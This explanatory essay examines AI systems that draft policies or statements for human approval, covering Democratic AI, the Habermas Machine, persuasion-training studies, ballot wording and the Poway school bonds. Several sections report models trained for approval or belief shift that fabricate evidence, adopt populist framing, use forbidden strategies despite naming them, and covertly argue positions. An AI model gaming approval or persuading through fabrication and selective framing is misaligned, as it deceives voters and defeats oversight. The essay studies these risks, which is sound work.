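Free riding and the richest player's withdrawal also appeared within ten rounds, early enough for voters to know about them. If a rule had first caused harm in round fifteen, voters could not have known, and training would not have discouraged the rule either, because the simulated games also stopped at round ten.

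The network could only set four payouts each round. It could not talk to the voters, who knew the two rules only as referee A and referee B. It could win a vote by paying people in a way they liked, but it could not make a bad rule sound attractive. It also had no memory of earlier rounds, so it could not single out a player based on past behaviour.

The game was also closed, in that the group's choice harmed nobody outside it. The chance of playing the final game under a rule equalled that rule's share of the vote, so players had no reason to vote tactically.

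Koster and colleagues did not remove these conditions one at a time, so their experiments cannot show which mattered most. People might also have voted differently if someone had explained the rules to them in words. Earlier research, mostly on risky choices, suggests that people sometimes act differently when they are given a description than when they learn from experience.

How close the match was also depends on whose benefit one counts. In the preprint, a group's total contribution did not predict its members' votes once the analysis accounted for their own payouts. After voting, players answered several questions about the two referees, and by far the best predictor of a player's vote was which referee she thought would leave her better off. Votes cast mostly out of self-interest still favoured a productive rule, because a rule that ruins the fund soon cuts most players' payouts.

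### What a majority can vote away

A rule that the richest player in each group hates and all the others like would win 75 percent of the vote, so the overall shares in the table could hide serious losses to the richest players. The AI was more willing than the human referees to give these players a low payout.

This is a different problem from evaluation error, because the richest player can see exactly what the rule costs her but is outvoted. Whether that is unfair depends on one's view of redistribution. Koster and colleagues think it is less of a concern in their game, since disadvantaged people outnumber advantaged ones in real economies too. They accept that the same method could sacrifice other minorities, and suggest building protections into the training objective, much as constitutions limit what majorities can do.

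The richest player did have one protection. She could stop contributing, so the network had to learn not to push her that far. Many minorities have nothing comparable to withhold. If a road scheme requires demolishing one housing estate, the tenants can't stop the road by refusing to cooperate, and a drafter that needs only a majority can ignore them.

Koster and colleagues present their method as a way to find policies for people to consider, with humans choosing the rival policies and deciding what to adopt. They say their results do not support government by AI. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) criticize AI researchers for using the word "democratic" to describe work on voting that is only loosely connected to the word's political meaning.

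### The Habermas Machine

Two years later, some of the same researchers built a system that does write text for people's approval. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. It works as follows:

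1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A reward model predicts, from each person's opinion, how she would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as if they were ballots in a ranked-choice election, and the best-placed drafts go to the group.
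5. The members rank those drafts and write criticisms of the winner. The system then produces revised statements, and the members rank again.

People vote only on drafts that have already won a simulated vote. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers how much each person likes each draft instead of asking them. This is the selection by predicted approval that the simple model describes, with a separate prediction for each voter.

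The main test had 75 groups, each with a human mediator who could earn a bonus by writing the statement that the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the analysis controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

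Between 64 and 68 percent of participants preferred the statement revised using the group's criticisms to the first one. Statements revised with the criticisms also beat statements revised without them, so the preference was not just a matter of people liking whatever they have worked on. Minority opinions made up 29 percent of the total on average, and the revisions raised their weight in the statements from 0.29 to 0.36.

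Group members' views also converged. The gap between the majority and minority on a question widened by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent over the sessions, while views on Brexit did not change.

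These shifts make approval harder to use as a measure, because a draft can win approval by fitting what people think or by changing it. A coin payout can hardly change what people think. Tessler and colleagues looked for signs that slanted statements were swaying people and found none. Groups that saw more statements leaning one way were not significantly more likely to move that way. But they had trained their system to find statements people would endorse, whereas other developers have trained models to change minds.

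### Is endorsement the right thing to measure?

Critics mainly object that the designers chose agreement as both the goal and the test of success. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that this choice settled, before anyone took part, whether democracy aims at consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the system keeps participation private and reduces citizens to producing and rating opinions. The participants also did not set the agenda, because a language model generated the questions and researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments.

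Henrik Skaug Sætra's *Computation and Deliberation*, on BLOG@CACM, objects most directly to what the experiment measured. Deliberation is supposed to build respect, trust and empathy between people who disagree, and he faults the experiment for measuring none of these. A group could endorse a statement because its wording hides a conflict the members never discussed. He also worries that people who think an AI is neutral will examine its statements less carefully.

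Tessler and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. They argue that a group statement can record disagreement instead of expressing a single view, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair, even if they would have written something else. They accept that the machine does not check facts and that ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement, but say that other democratic procedures have the same weakness. They want any real use of the machine to be part of a larger process with balanced participation.

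The later paper *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys from the original experiments. Participants mostly felt they had influenced the outcome, often said they had learned about other people's views, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a position. This partly answers Sætra, although people can learn what their opponents think without coming to trust them.

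Both sides have a point, because they are judging the machine for different uses. If a group wants a statement that all its members can sign, endorsement is close to the goal itself, so Goodhart's law is little concern. It becomes a problem when someone treats high endorsement as evidence that the statement recommends a good policy.

### Judging words and judging results

Nobody carried out the policies in the Habermas Machine's statements, so a participant who endorsed a higher minimum wage never saw its effect on wages or jobs. The citizens' assembly also left out the expert evidence that such assemblies normally hear. The experiment could show that people liked a statement, but not whether they were right to like it.

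Approval is therefore better evidence of a good policy in the coin game than with the Habermas Machine. In the coin game, voters could see the lower payouts a bad rule produced and vote against it. With the Habermas Machine, a statement that would lead to a bad policy loses support only if someone foresees the problem while reading. If an AI drafted laws for citizens to approve, the citizens would also have to foresee problems, unless they could try a law out before voting on it. The favourable results of Democratic AI are therefore weak evidence of how such an AI would behave.

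A system that drafts statements in words can also win approval by being vague. Suppose five neighbours disagree about traffic. All five might endorse a statement that the council should cut congestion while keeping travel affordable, but only three might endorse a charge of £5 a day. The vague statement wins more approval because each neighbour can read it as the policy she would like. Whoever carries it out will then have to make the choice the group avoided.

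Tessler and colleagues acknowledged this danger in 2026, warning that applying the method to large groups and optimizing for endorsement could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". The small-group statements had been informative, but a thousand people share fewer specific views than five do. They also report that the simulated election did more than any other part of the machine to raise endorsement in the original tests, so it may also be the part most likely to make the statements bland.

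Their proposed remedies include showing participants the machine's predictions about them, so that they can correct mistakes, and supplying trustworthy information on the topic. For large groups, they suggest working in layers. A thousand people would form 100 tables of ten, each table would agree on a statement, and the machine would then look for agreement among the tables. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. They also note that the method assumes people give honest opinions, and that some may learn to exaggerate to shift the result in their favor.

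### Newer systems

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes selecting statements for more than endorsement. Its score rewards a statement for covering the main groups of opinion and including minority views, and penalizes it for leaving out important criticisms. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, and nothing would pass without human ratification. The right to challenge single clauses would bring reviewers closer to Pettit's editors than a veto alone does.

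But the extra terms are also proxies. They measure how similar a statement's wording is to what participants wrote, so a drafter could score well on minority views by mentioning an objection in one clause and dismissing it in the next. Zaghouani's design is meant to guard against some kinds of manipulation, but it is a blueprint that he has not tested on people.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about vague text. In the system it describes, an AI agent interviews each person and then represents them in a discussion with other agents, while another AI, the Policy Writer, redrafts the policy as the agents talk. The team first ran 1,000 discussions on how to govern swarms of AI agents, using simulated people. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, and the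 simulated people were readily satisfied with the results.

Anthis and colleagues responded by replacing written policies with budgets. The agents had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so more money for one meant less for another, and disagreement appeared. Simulated people may be easier to please than real ones, which would explain part of the earlier agreement. But the switch to budgets changed the outcome even though the people were still simulated, so the form of the policy must have mattered too. Written policies let the drafter offer something to everyone without saying who would get less.

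A budget makes trade-offs visible, but the outcome can still depend on factors unrelated to a proposal's merits. In nearly 6,000 further discussions, agents moved the final budget closer to their person's wishes when instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later or ran on certain models also had more influence.

The team then tried the system with 746 real participants, who preferred being represented by agents to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Most liked taking part themselves best. Compared with the single AI, representation by agents produced 68 percent of the gain in satisfaction that direct participation did, and 82 percent of the gain in perceived fairness. Both figures measure how people felt about the process, not the quality of the budgets.

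*Habermolt* (2026) explains the appeal of such delegation. Systems like the Habermas Machine speed up mediation, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so human attention limits how much these systems can do. AI representatives remove that limit. But if they also cast the final vote, they remove a check that worked in the coin game. The real vote in that game differed from the virtual players' forecast by as much as 13 percentage points, and the researchers found out only because people had voted.

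## Persuasive framing by language models trained to win people over

The network in the coin game could not talk to the voters, but a drafter that uses language can change how a policy looks without changing its contents. It can do this through framing, which is the choice of what to emphasize, what to omit and which words to use. Framing can increase evaluation error even when every sentence is true, although models trained to persuade have also produced many false statements.

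### Campaign statements for simulated voters

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to write campaign statements for congressional candidates. Each model wrote two statements for each of 1,024 real candidate biographies. Twenty simulated voters, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different persona, compared the two statements, wrote down their thoughts and picked one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the statement most voters preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the voters' written thoughts. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

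El and Zou tested the trained models on another 1,024 candidates, with the simulated voters comparing each model's statements to those of its untrained version. They then used GPT-4o to check the statements for disinformation and for populist rhetoric, which sets "the people" against a corrupt or dangerous enemy.

| Model and training | Share of contests won | Disinformation, before and after | Populist rhetoric, before and after |
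|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred statements only | 54.16% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Llama, with text feedback | 54.87% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Qwen, preferred statements only | 52.41% | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Qwen, with text feedback | 53.04% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |

The 4.9 percent gain in vote share in the abstract comes from Llama, but the 22.3 percent increase in disinformation and 12.5 percent increase in populist rhetoric presented with it come from Qwen. Both increases are relative. For Llama with text feedback, disinformation rose by about a quarter, which means one extra misleading statement in every 75.

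The increase in disinformation is also less certain than the increase in populist rhetoric. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, and in the last run it flagged slightly fewer statements from the trained Llama model (5.47 percent) than from the untrained one (5.66 percent). They also repeated the whole experiment with simulated voters built from demographic profiles instead of biographies. On average, populist rhetoric rose again, by 19 percent, but disinformation did not change.

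In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained model described him as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". El and Zou accept that populism can express genuine public feeling, but they count it as a harm when a model adopts it simply because it wins approval. Policy drafters have a narrower reason to worry, because a sentence about an enemy doesn't describe what the policy would do, so approval won that way is weaker evidence that the policy is good.

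Training does not always make a model less honest. When El and Zou trained Llama to write social media posts, its posts became more engaging, and the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent after training with text feedback. This fits the covariance condition, under which a feature spreads only if it tends to accompany approval. The training pressure was also mild, since the model learned from the better of two statements and trained on the data only once.

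El and Zou tested the sales pitches on real people, but not the campaign statements. People preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). This is close to its success rate with simulated customers, so the gains in appeal seem to carry over to real people. It is less clear whether the side effects would too, because real people know things that simulated ones don't and may react badly to a claim they recognise as false.

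### A prosecutor rewarded for changing the juror's mind

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, put models under much stronger pressure. They used 1,221 criminal cases heard at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, so any evidence the model cites from outside the list is a fabrication. The model plays the prosecutor and addresses the juror three times. A second model plays the juror and reports after each turn how likely it is to convict. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward is:

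reward = juror's final belief − juror's initial belief

Nothing in this formula depends on whether the defendant did it.

A "stubborn" juror starts at 0.1, so the largest possible shift is 0.9. Over 100 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B's average shift against this juror rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and its fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six. The larger Qwen3-8B's average shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86, with a similar increase in fabrications. Both models also fabricated more when Wei and colleagues tested them on tasks they had not trained on, such as persuading a buyer to view a house.

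The trained Qwen3-4B used false information in nearly all cases against the stubborn juror, compared with 73 percent against a neutral juror who started at 0.5. By analogy, a public that is hard to win over might give a drafter more reason to invent facts, unless the public can check them.

Wei and colleagues then examined which kinds of argument earned higher rewards. They classed 31 persuasive strategies as acceptable and 11 as unacceptable, and looked for them in 8,800 exchanges from untrained models. They adjusted for the strength of each case and for differences between models and prompts. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change its belief were among the strategies most strongly associated with large shifts in that belief. But several honest strategies, including logical appeals, were also associated with larger shifts. The reward was the same whether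 a shift came from logic or from invented evidence, so training could reinforce whichever strategies were easiest for the model to use.

These are correlations in a simulation, and the juror may have been unusually easy to fool. The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and audited the arguments for dishonesty, so it could find fabrications when told to look for them and still be persuaded by arguments that contained them. People may have a similar weakness, since a voter who could check a claim in five minutes often won't think to do so.

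Some of the fabrications were probably mistakes rather than deliberate deception. In the case of Francis Smith, tried in 1804 for killing Thomas Millwood during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, one fabricated claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether claims like this were accurate. The further a model had gone through training, the more often it labelled the same false claims as true, and it was less accurate when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately. Training a model to draft more persuasively may therefore make it worse at checking its own claims.

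### Which safeguards helped

Telling the models which strategies were unacceptable reduced their use at first, by 6 percent for Qwen3-4B and 14 percent for Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning them beforehand on 614 honest arguments reduced it further, by as much as 45 percent. Most of this benefit disappeared as the models were trained to shift beliefs. Sometimes a model correctly listed the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning and then used them in its answer.

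The models learned to detect fabrications almost perfectly, but they still used about as many unacceptable strategies as before. The reward had not changed, so they were still not rewarded for leaving out claims they could identify as false.

Wei and colleagues cut the number of unacceptable strategies by more than half by penalizing them. They subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one the auditor found, so three would cancel the largest possible gain against the stubborn juror. When the models had first been trained on honest arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini, the reduction was 72 percent for Qwen3-4B and 61 percent for Qwen3-8B. Coercive strategies fell more than distortions of the evidence.

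The penalty also limited how persuasive the models became. Training on belief shift alone increased it by roughly 75 percent for the smaller model and 130 percent for the larger. With the honest examples and the penalty, the increases were 31 and 49 percent. To use the penalty, a developer whose contract depends on winning votes would have to accept a less persuasive model.

A policy would also be harder to audit than a prosecution. The Old Bailey auditor had a complete list of evidence to compare with each argument. No such list exists for a claim that a road toll will shorten commutes by six minutes. The claim may be a good forecast, a bad one or an invention. The auditor's verdict would be another proxy, and a drafter trained against it could learn to mislead in ways the auditor misses.

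### Information and accuracy in conversations with people

Real people do not seem to reward falsehood the way the simulated juror did. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Most participants talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers then used an AI with web search to check 466,769 factual claims the models made, and confirmed that its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers.

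The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. Models prompted to emphasize facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be persuasive. Some techniques from psychology, such as framing an argument around the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

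The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. When prompted for facts and evidence, the newer version made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 percent were accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than ten, and 78 percent were accurate.

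One of the methods Hackenburg and colleagues tested closely resembles a drafter choosing among many versions. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Commercial models became only about 0.6 points more persuasive, perhaps because their replies varied less, giving the reward model less to choose from.

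But the false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. Across all their conditions, inaccurate claims gave no extra advantage once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce many facts gets more of them wrong. If so, a penalty for false claims might reduce a drafter's persuasiveness less with human voters than it did with the simulated juror.

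Accurate claims can still mislead people. A drafter could give twenty true facts about the jobs and visitors that a stadium would bring, and none about who pays for its upkeep. The fact-checks rated each claim separately, so they could not detect what a model had left out.

A conversation moved people 41 percent more than a 200-word message written by GPT-4o, and 52 percent more than one by GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the messages alone still moved people by about 7 points. A drafter that supplies a short argument with each policy would be writing something similar. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

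Getting people to act can require different strategies from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, used similar conversations to ask people to sign real petitions. In their second study, these conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A drafter could therefore win a referendum without changing many minds, by getting its supporters to vote without also mobilizing its opponents.

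### Covert persuasion and open argument

All these participants had agreed to talk with a model about an issue it had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some of these people to a version that covertly argued against their view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. For eight weeks, this version made its case whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

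Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. When opinion is treated as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion made a difference of 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error, and the open conversation made a difference of 21 points.

The covert arguments were rare and short. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the chatbot mention basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically used 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments, but they were no more persuaded. Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely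 to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it.

A policy vote is more like the open conversation. The drafter does not need to wait for a chance to raise the subject, because the measure is already on the ballot, and it does not need to hide that it is trying to persuade. People in the open conversation rated their chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than did people who had chatted about autumn, but it still persuaded them. A notice saying that an AI wrote the case for a measure may therefore do little to protect voters.

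The 21 points are still a poor forecast of a referendum result. Velez and colleagues paid people to take part and measured their opinions immediately after the conversation. If the effect faded as it did in the British experiments, 8 or 9 points would remain a month later. More importantly for a drafter, few voters would have such a conversation, and most will see little beyond the title and summary on the ballot.

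### The wording on the ballot

In 1998 California voters passed Proposition 227 with 61 percent of the vote. It required schools to move most pupils learning English into English-only classes after a year. In 2016 voters repealed its central provisions by passing Proposition 58 with 74 percent. Citrin, Levy and Wong argue in *Politics and the English Language in California* that many voters did not know they were repealing anything, whereas newspapers attributed the reversal to a change in the state's population and attitudes.

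The official ballot label began with "English Proficiency". It said that the measure preserved the requirement for schools to make pupils proficient in English and authorized programmes taught in two languages. It did not mention Proposition 227. In September and October 2016, Citrin and colleagues showed different descriptions of the measure to random groups of registered voters.

| What voters read | Support in September | Support in October |
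|---|---|---|
| The official label | 68% | 69% |
| A description of the repeal | 30% | not tested |
| A description of the repeal, with an argument from each side | 38% | 46% |

White and Latino voters supported the measure about equally when they saw the official label, which did not mention the repeal. When the September survey described the repeal without arguments for or against it, support fell to 25 percent among white voters and 41 percent among Latino voters.

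This comparison probably exaggerates how much the omission mattered. The description of the repeal was also a frame, because it said pupils could take some classes in their native language throughout high school, which is the least popular form of bilingual education. Citrin and colleagues think Proposition 58 might have passed narrowly even if voters had understood it and heard the economic arguments. It may also have been a good policy, since research had not shown that Proposition 227 helped pupils learn English faster. But even if the policy was good, the label made the vote poor evidence of informed consent.

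Wording can matter even when a subject is familiar. In a survey experiment published in 2015, the political scientist Craig Burnett and a colleague tested different ballot texts on two issues where they expected opinions to be fixed. Burnett told The Daily Signal that "simple changes to the text had significant impacts". The effect was much smaller when people also saw which prominent interest groups had endorsed each side. Voters who don't read a measure can still learn a lot from seeing who supports it. In a follow-up survey, only 6 percent of people clicked on a highlighted link to the full text just below the summary.

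Burnett also said that nobody can know for certain whether wording decided a real election, since nobody can hold the same election twice. A 2010 error in California came close to such a test. Courts had ordered changes to the ballot wording of two propositions, but Fresno County used the old wording while the rest of the state used the new. Binder, Childers and Johnson (2015) compared the results in *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*. The wording affected the vote on Proposition 22, a little-noticed measure about the division of tax revenue between state and local government. It had no statistically significant effect on the vote on Proposition 23, a vigorously contested measure to overturn the state's global warming law.

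Other information can therefore cancel much, and perhaps all, of the effect of framing, but only if someone supplies it. Supporters of Proposition 58 raised about $5.7 million, while its opponents raised nothing.

Opponents who do campaign have some advantages. The Journalist's Resource, a research guide for reporters, describes experiments by Joshua Dyck and Shanna Pearson-Merkowitz which suggest that arguments move voters towards "no" more easily than towards "yes". *All or Nothing*, a survey experiment on real measures from 2022, found that when a measure contains several provisions, voters give more weight to the ones they dislike, and that this imbalance was greatest for the most complex issue. Drafters therefore have a strong reason to keep an unpopular provision out of the summary, and opponents have an equally strong reason to publicize it.

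### Framing that a drafter could rely on

A drafter would do best with a true but selective summary of a measure that nobody is campaigning against. In the Proposition 58 surveys, support was more than 20 points higher with the official label than with any description of the repeal. A true but selective summary also gives a court little to correct, unlike the Massachusetts summary, which contained a false statement about a tax rate.

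Human officials already choose flattering words. In 2026 Virginia's Democratic officials asked voters to approve new congressional districts "to restore fairness in the upcoming elections", as The Washington Times (2026) reported, and Republicans objected to the word "fairness". An organized opposition made sure voters heard another account of the measure. An AI drafter could write hundreds of measures a year, and the public could not hold a real campaign about each one. The wording would then make a difference for most of them, as it does for Proposition 22.

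One-sided information would also help the drafter win approval, but only from people who read its arguments or talk to it, and part of the effect would fade before the vote. An opponent with a comparable AI could respond with its own information. Without a rival, the drafter would face no such response unless citizens had independent advisers.

Fabrication seems a poor strategy with real voters, since it risks exposure and, on the evidence from Britain, adds little persuasive power. A drafter might still learn to fabricate, because real votes are so few that it would train mostly on simulated citizens. In the Old Bailey experiment, fabrication was associated with larger shifts in the simulated juror's belief. The drafter could then continue to fabricate in real referendums, where doing so does little to help it win.

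## Deferred costs in the Poway school bonds

In February 2008, voters in part of the Poway Unified School District, in San Diego County, California, let the district borrow $179 million to finish renovating its schools. District leaders had promised not to raise the property tax rate. They kept that promise in 2011 by borrowing $105 million of the total through a loan that requires no payments for 20 years and will cost $981 million to repay by 2051. People designed the ballot measure and the loan, but an AI drafter under pressure to win approval would have the same reason to move costs beyond the years that voters think about.

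### What voters approved

A 2002 measure had let the district borrow $198 million and add a property tax of $55 per $100,000 of assessed value. The work it funded ran late and over budget. By 2008, house prices were falling and unemployment was rising, so it was a bad time to ask for a tax increase. The district instead asked voters to keep the existing tax for an estimated 11 to 14 more years, according to Voice of San Diego, the local news organisation whose 2012 report made the deal notorious. This measure, Proposition C, needed 55 percent of the vote and won 63.9 percent.

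Voters authorized the district to borrow, and the board set the repayment terms later. Legally, the voters also agreed to whatever property tax the repayments would require, because the county must raise the rate if the existing tax brings in too little. The 2,200-word ballot statement included no estimate of the total cost and did not mention the kind of bond the district would use. In their ballot argument, the opponents also missed how expensive it would be to postpone payments for 20 years.

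The eventual payment schedule may not have been legal at the time of the vote. According to the Senate Governance & Finance Committee's *School Bonds* (2013), an analysis for California legislators, a state rule had kept annual payments on such 40-year bonds roughly level until the legislature repealed it in 2009.

*PUSD's Prop C* (Cruse, 2012), a blog post by a local critic, quotes an estimate of the total cost that was not on the ballot. The estimate came from a 2008 analysis by the San Diego County Taxpayers Association, which put total repayments at $497.4 million and expected the tax to last until 2044. The association endorsed the measure without asking how the district would borrow, and its president's name came first among the supporters listed on the ballot. She later said she would not have recommended the endorsement if she had known the full implications.

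The estimate was also far too low. California Policy Center's *Capital Appreciation Bonds*, a critical think-tank account, puts repayments on the whole $179 million at $1.27 billion.

### How a capital appreciation bond works

With an ordinary bond, a district pays interest every year, so taxpayers start paying soon after the vote. With a capital appreciation bond, it pays nothing until the bond matures. The unpaid interest joins the debt and earns interest itself:

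repayment = amount borrowed × (1 + interest rate)^years

In an example from the California Policy Center, a district sells a bond for $1,477 at 5 percent interest and pays back $5,000 after 25 years. An ordinary bond for the same amount and at the same rate would cost about $74 a year in interest and $3,323 in all.

A promise about today's tax rate favours the more expensive bond. Poway's $55 tax raised about $11 million a year, and the district had already committed all of it for the next 20 years to earlier debts. Borrowing the $105 million at 5 percent and repaying it in 30 equal annual instalments would have required about $6.8 million a year, or $34 of extra tax per $100,000 of assessed value. The owner of a home assessed at $300,000 would have paid about $102 more a year.

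State law would probably have allowed this. It limits the tax for a single school bond measure to $60 per $100,000 in a district like Poway's, and on the same assumptions the whole $179 million would have needed a tax of about $58. Todd Gutschow, a board member, told Voice of San Diego that the board could have raised taxes, but that "it would just have been breaking the promises we made".

### What the loan will cost

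The payments start in the early 2030s at about $30 million a year and soon rise to about $50 million, where they stay until 2051. If the $981 million were all paid in 2041, the debt would have grown to 9.34 times its original size in 30 years, which implies interest of roughly 7.7 percent a year.

The true rate was somewhat lower, because the district received more than the official $105 million. Voice of San Diego found that investors paid about $30 million extra across the 2009 and 2011 bond sales in exchange for higher interest. Even if all of that had come from the 2011 sale, the rate would still be about 6.8 percent. Repaying the extra money will cost about $220 million.

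The present cost depends on the discount rate, the annual percentage by which one marks down a future payment. The table compares Poway's loan with the ordinary 30-year loan described above. The 5 percent interest on the ordinary loan is a reasonable guess, since *Getting the Vote* (Boyson and Liu, 2023) reports an average of 4.5 percent across 2,591 California school bond issues.

| Discount rate | Poway's loan | Ordinary loan of $105 million |
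|---|---|---|
| 0% | $981 million | $205 million |
| 3% | $404 million | $134 million |
| 5% | $227 million | $105 million |
| 7.7% | $105 million | $79 million |

Poway's bonds repay more than nine times the sum borrowed, while ordinary school bonds repay two to three times. Part of the difference comes from the delay in repayment. With 2 percent inflation, $981 million in 2041 would buy what $542 million bought in 2011. At 5 percent interest, $105 million left unpaid for 30 years would grow to $454 million. But even after adjusting for the delay with discount rates of 3 to 5 percent, Poway's loan costs two to three times as much as an ordinary one.

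The right discount rate also depends on who pays. Someone who postpones her own bill can invest the money in the meantime, so she can reasonably discount the bill at the return she expects. In Poway, the people who saved money and the people who will pay are often different. A homeowner who voted yes in 2008 and moved away in 2025 paid nothing towards this loan, unless the buyer noticed the debt and offered less for the house. A child who was five at the time of the vote will be 28 when the payments begin. Nobody invested the earlier residents' savings on her behalf, so market returns are a poor reason to discount her bill. A better reason is that she is likely to be richer than they were, but that may not justify a rate as high as 5 percent.

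The district counted on rising property values to cover the payments. A tax of $55 per $100,000 of assessed value can raise $50 million a year only if total assessed value grows from about $20 billion to $91 billion. That growth would keep the tax rate steady but wouldn't reduce the amount the district owes. If a home worth $300,000 in 2011 keeps the same share of the district's total value, its owner will owe about $750 a year for this loan whatever happens to prices.

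The promised tax rate may not hold either. In 2020 the district proposed a new bond that would add at most $33.90 per $100,000. Voice of San Diego reported that, on the district's figures, its combined bond taxes could peak at around $150. That would leave at least $116 for the older bonds, about twice the promised rate.

### The district's defence

District officials accepted that the loan was expensive, but said it was one part of a $540 million programme that had renovated 24 schools. They said residents wanted the work done soon, and taxpayers should have understood that borrowing for longer without raising taxes would cost more. The loan cannot be refinanced, and the board said an option to refinance would have added about $100 million to the cost.

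Renovated schools are valuable. Boyson and Liu compared California districts where a bond narrowly passed with districts where one narrowly failed, and found that home prices rose more where the bond passed. Test scores also rose more, though not when the comparison included only the closest votes. But an ordinary loan would have paid for the same renovations, so their value justifies this loan only if voters would have rejected a cheaper one that raised their taxes immediately.

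Borrowing can also be defended as fair, since future pupils will use the buildings and future taxpayers can reasonably share the cost. That argument supports spreading payments over a building's life, but under Poway's schedule taxpayers pay nothing for the first 20 years of use. Cruse points out that the bonds also paid for portable classrooms and computers that will be long gone by 2051.

The argument that voters should have known is harder to accept, because the taxpayers' association had studied the measure and still did not understand what the district's plan involved.

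### Was it about votes?

When payments start immediately, a low tax rate is a fair sign of a cheap loan. It stops being a fair sign when a district promises a rate and then designs the loan to fit it. On this reading, Poway is an example of Goodhart's law, with the tax rate as the proxy for cost.

Other districts did the same. Voice of San Diego's *A Creative Borrowing Boom* (2012) found that three bond measures passed in San Diego County in 2008 had promised steady tax rates. San Diego Unified, the county's largest district, borrowed $164 million this way and will repay $1.25 billion. Boyson and Liu, who studied the text of 1,228 California school bond ballots, report that districts promising no tax increase issued capital appreciation bonds lasting up to 40 years. Ballots with that promise received about 3 percentage points more support, while those that stated an estimated tax cost received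 3.4 points less.

But some of the choices look like plain mismanagement. The county tax collector's staff warned the district against the deal in 2011, and the board went ahead. The district also did not need to raise extra cash at higher interest to keep its tax promise. The 2008 estimate of $497 million suggests that people expected a much cheaper loan when they voted, before property values fell further. The Senate committee blames those falling values and the legal limits on tax rates for the wider boom in these bonds. It cites research on 349 of the most expensive ones issued since 2007, which raised $2.9 billion and will cost $18.9 billion to repay.

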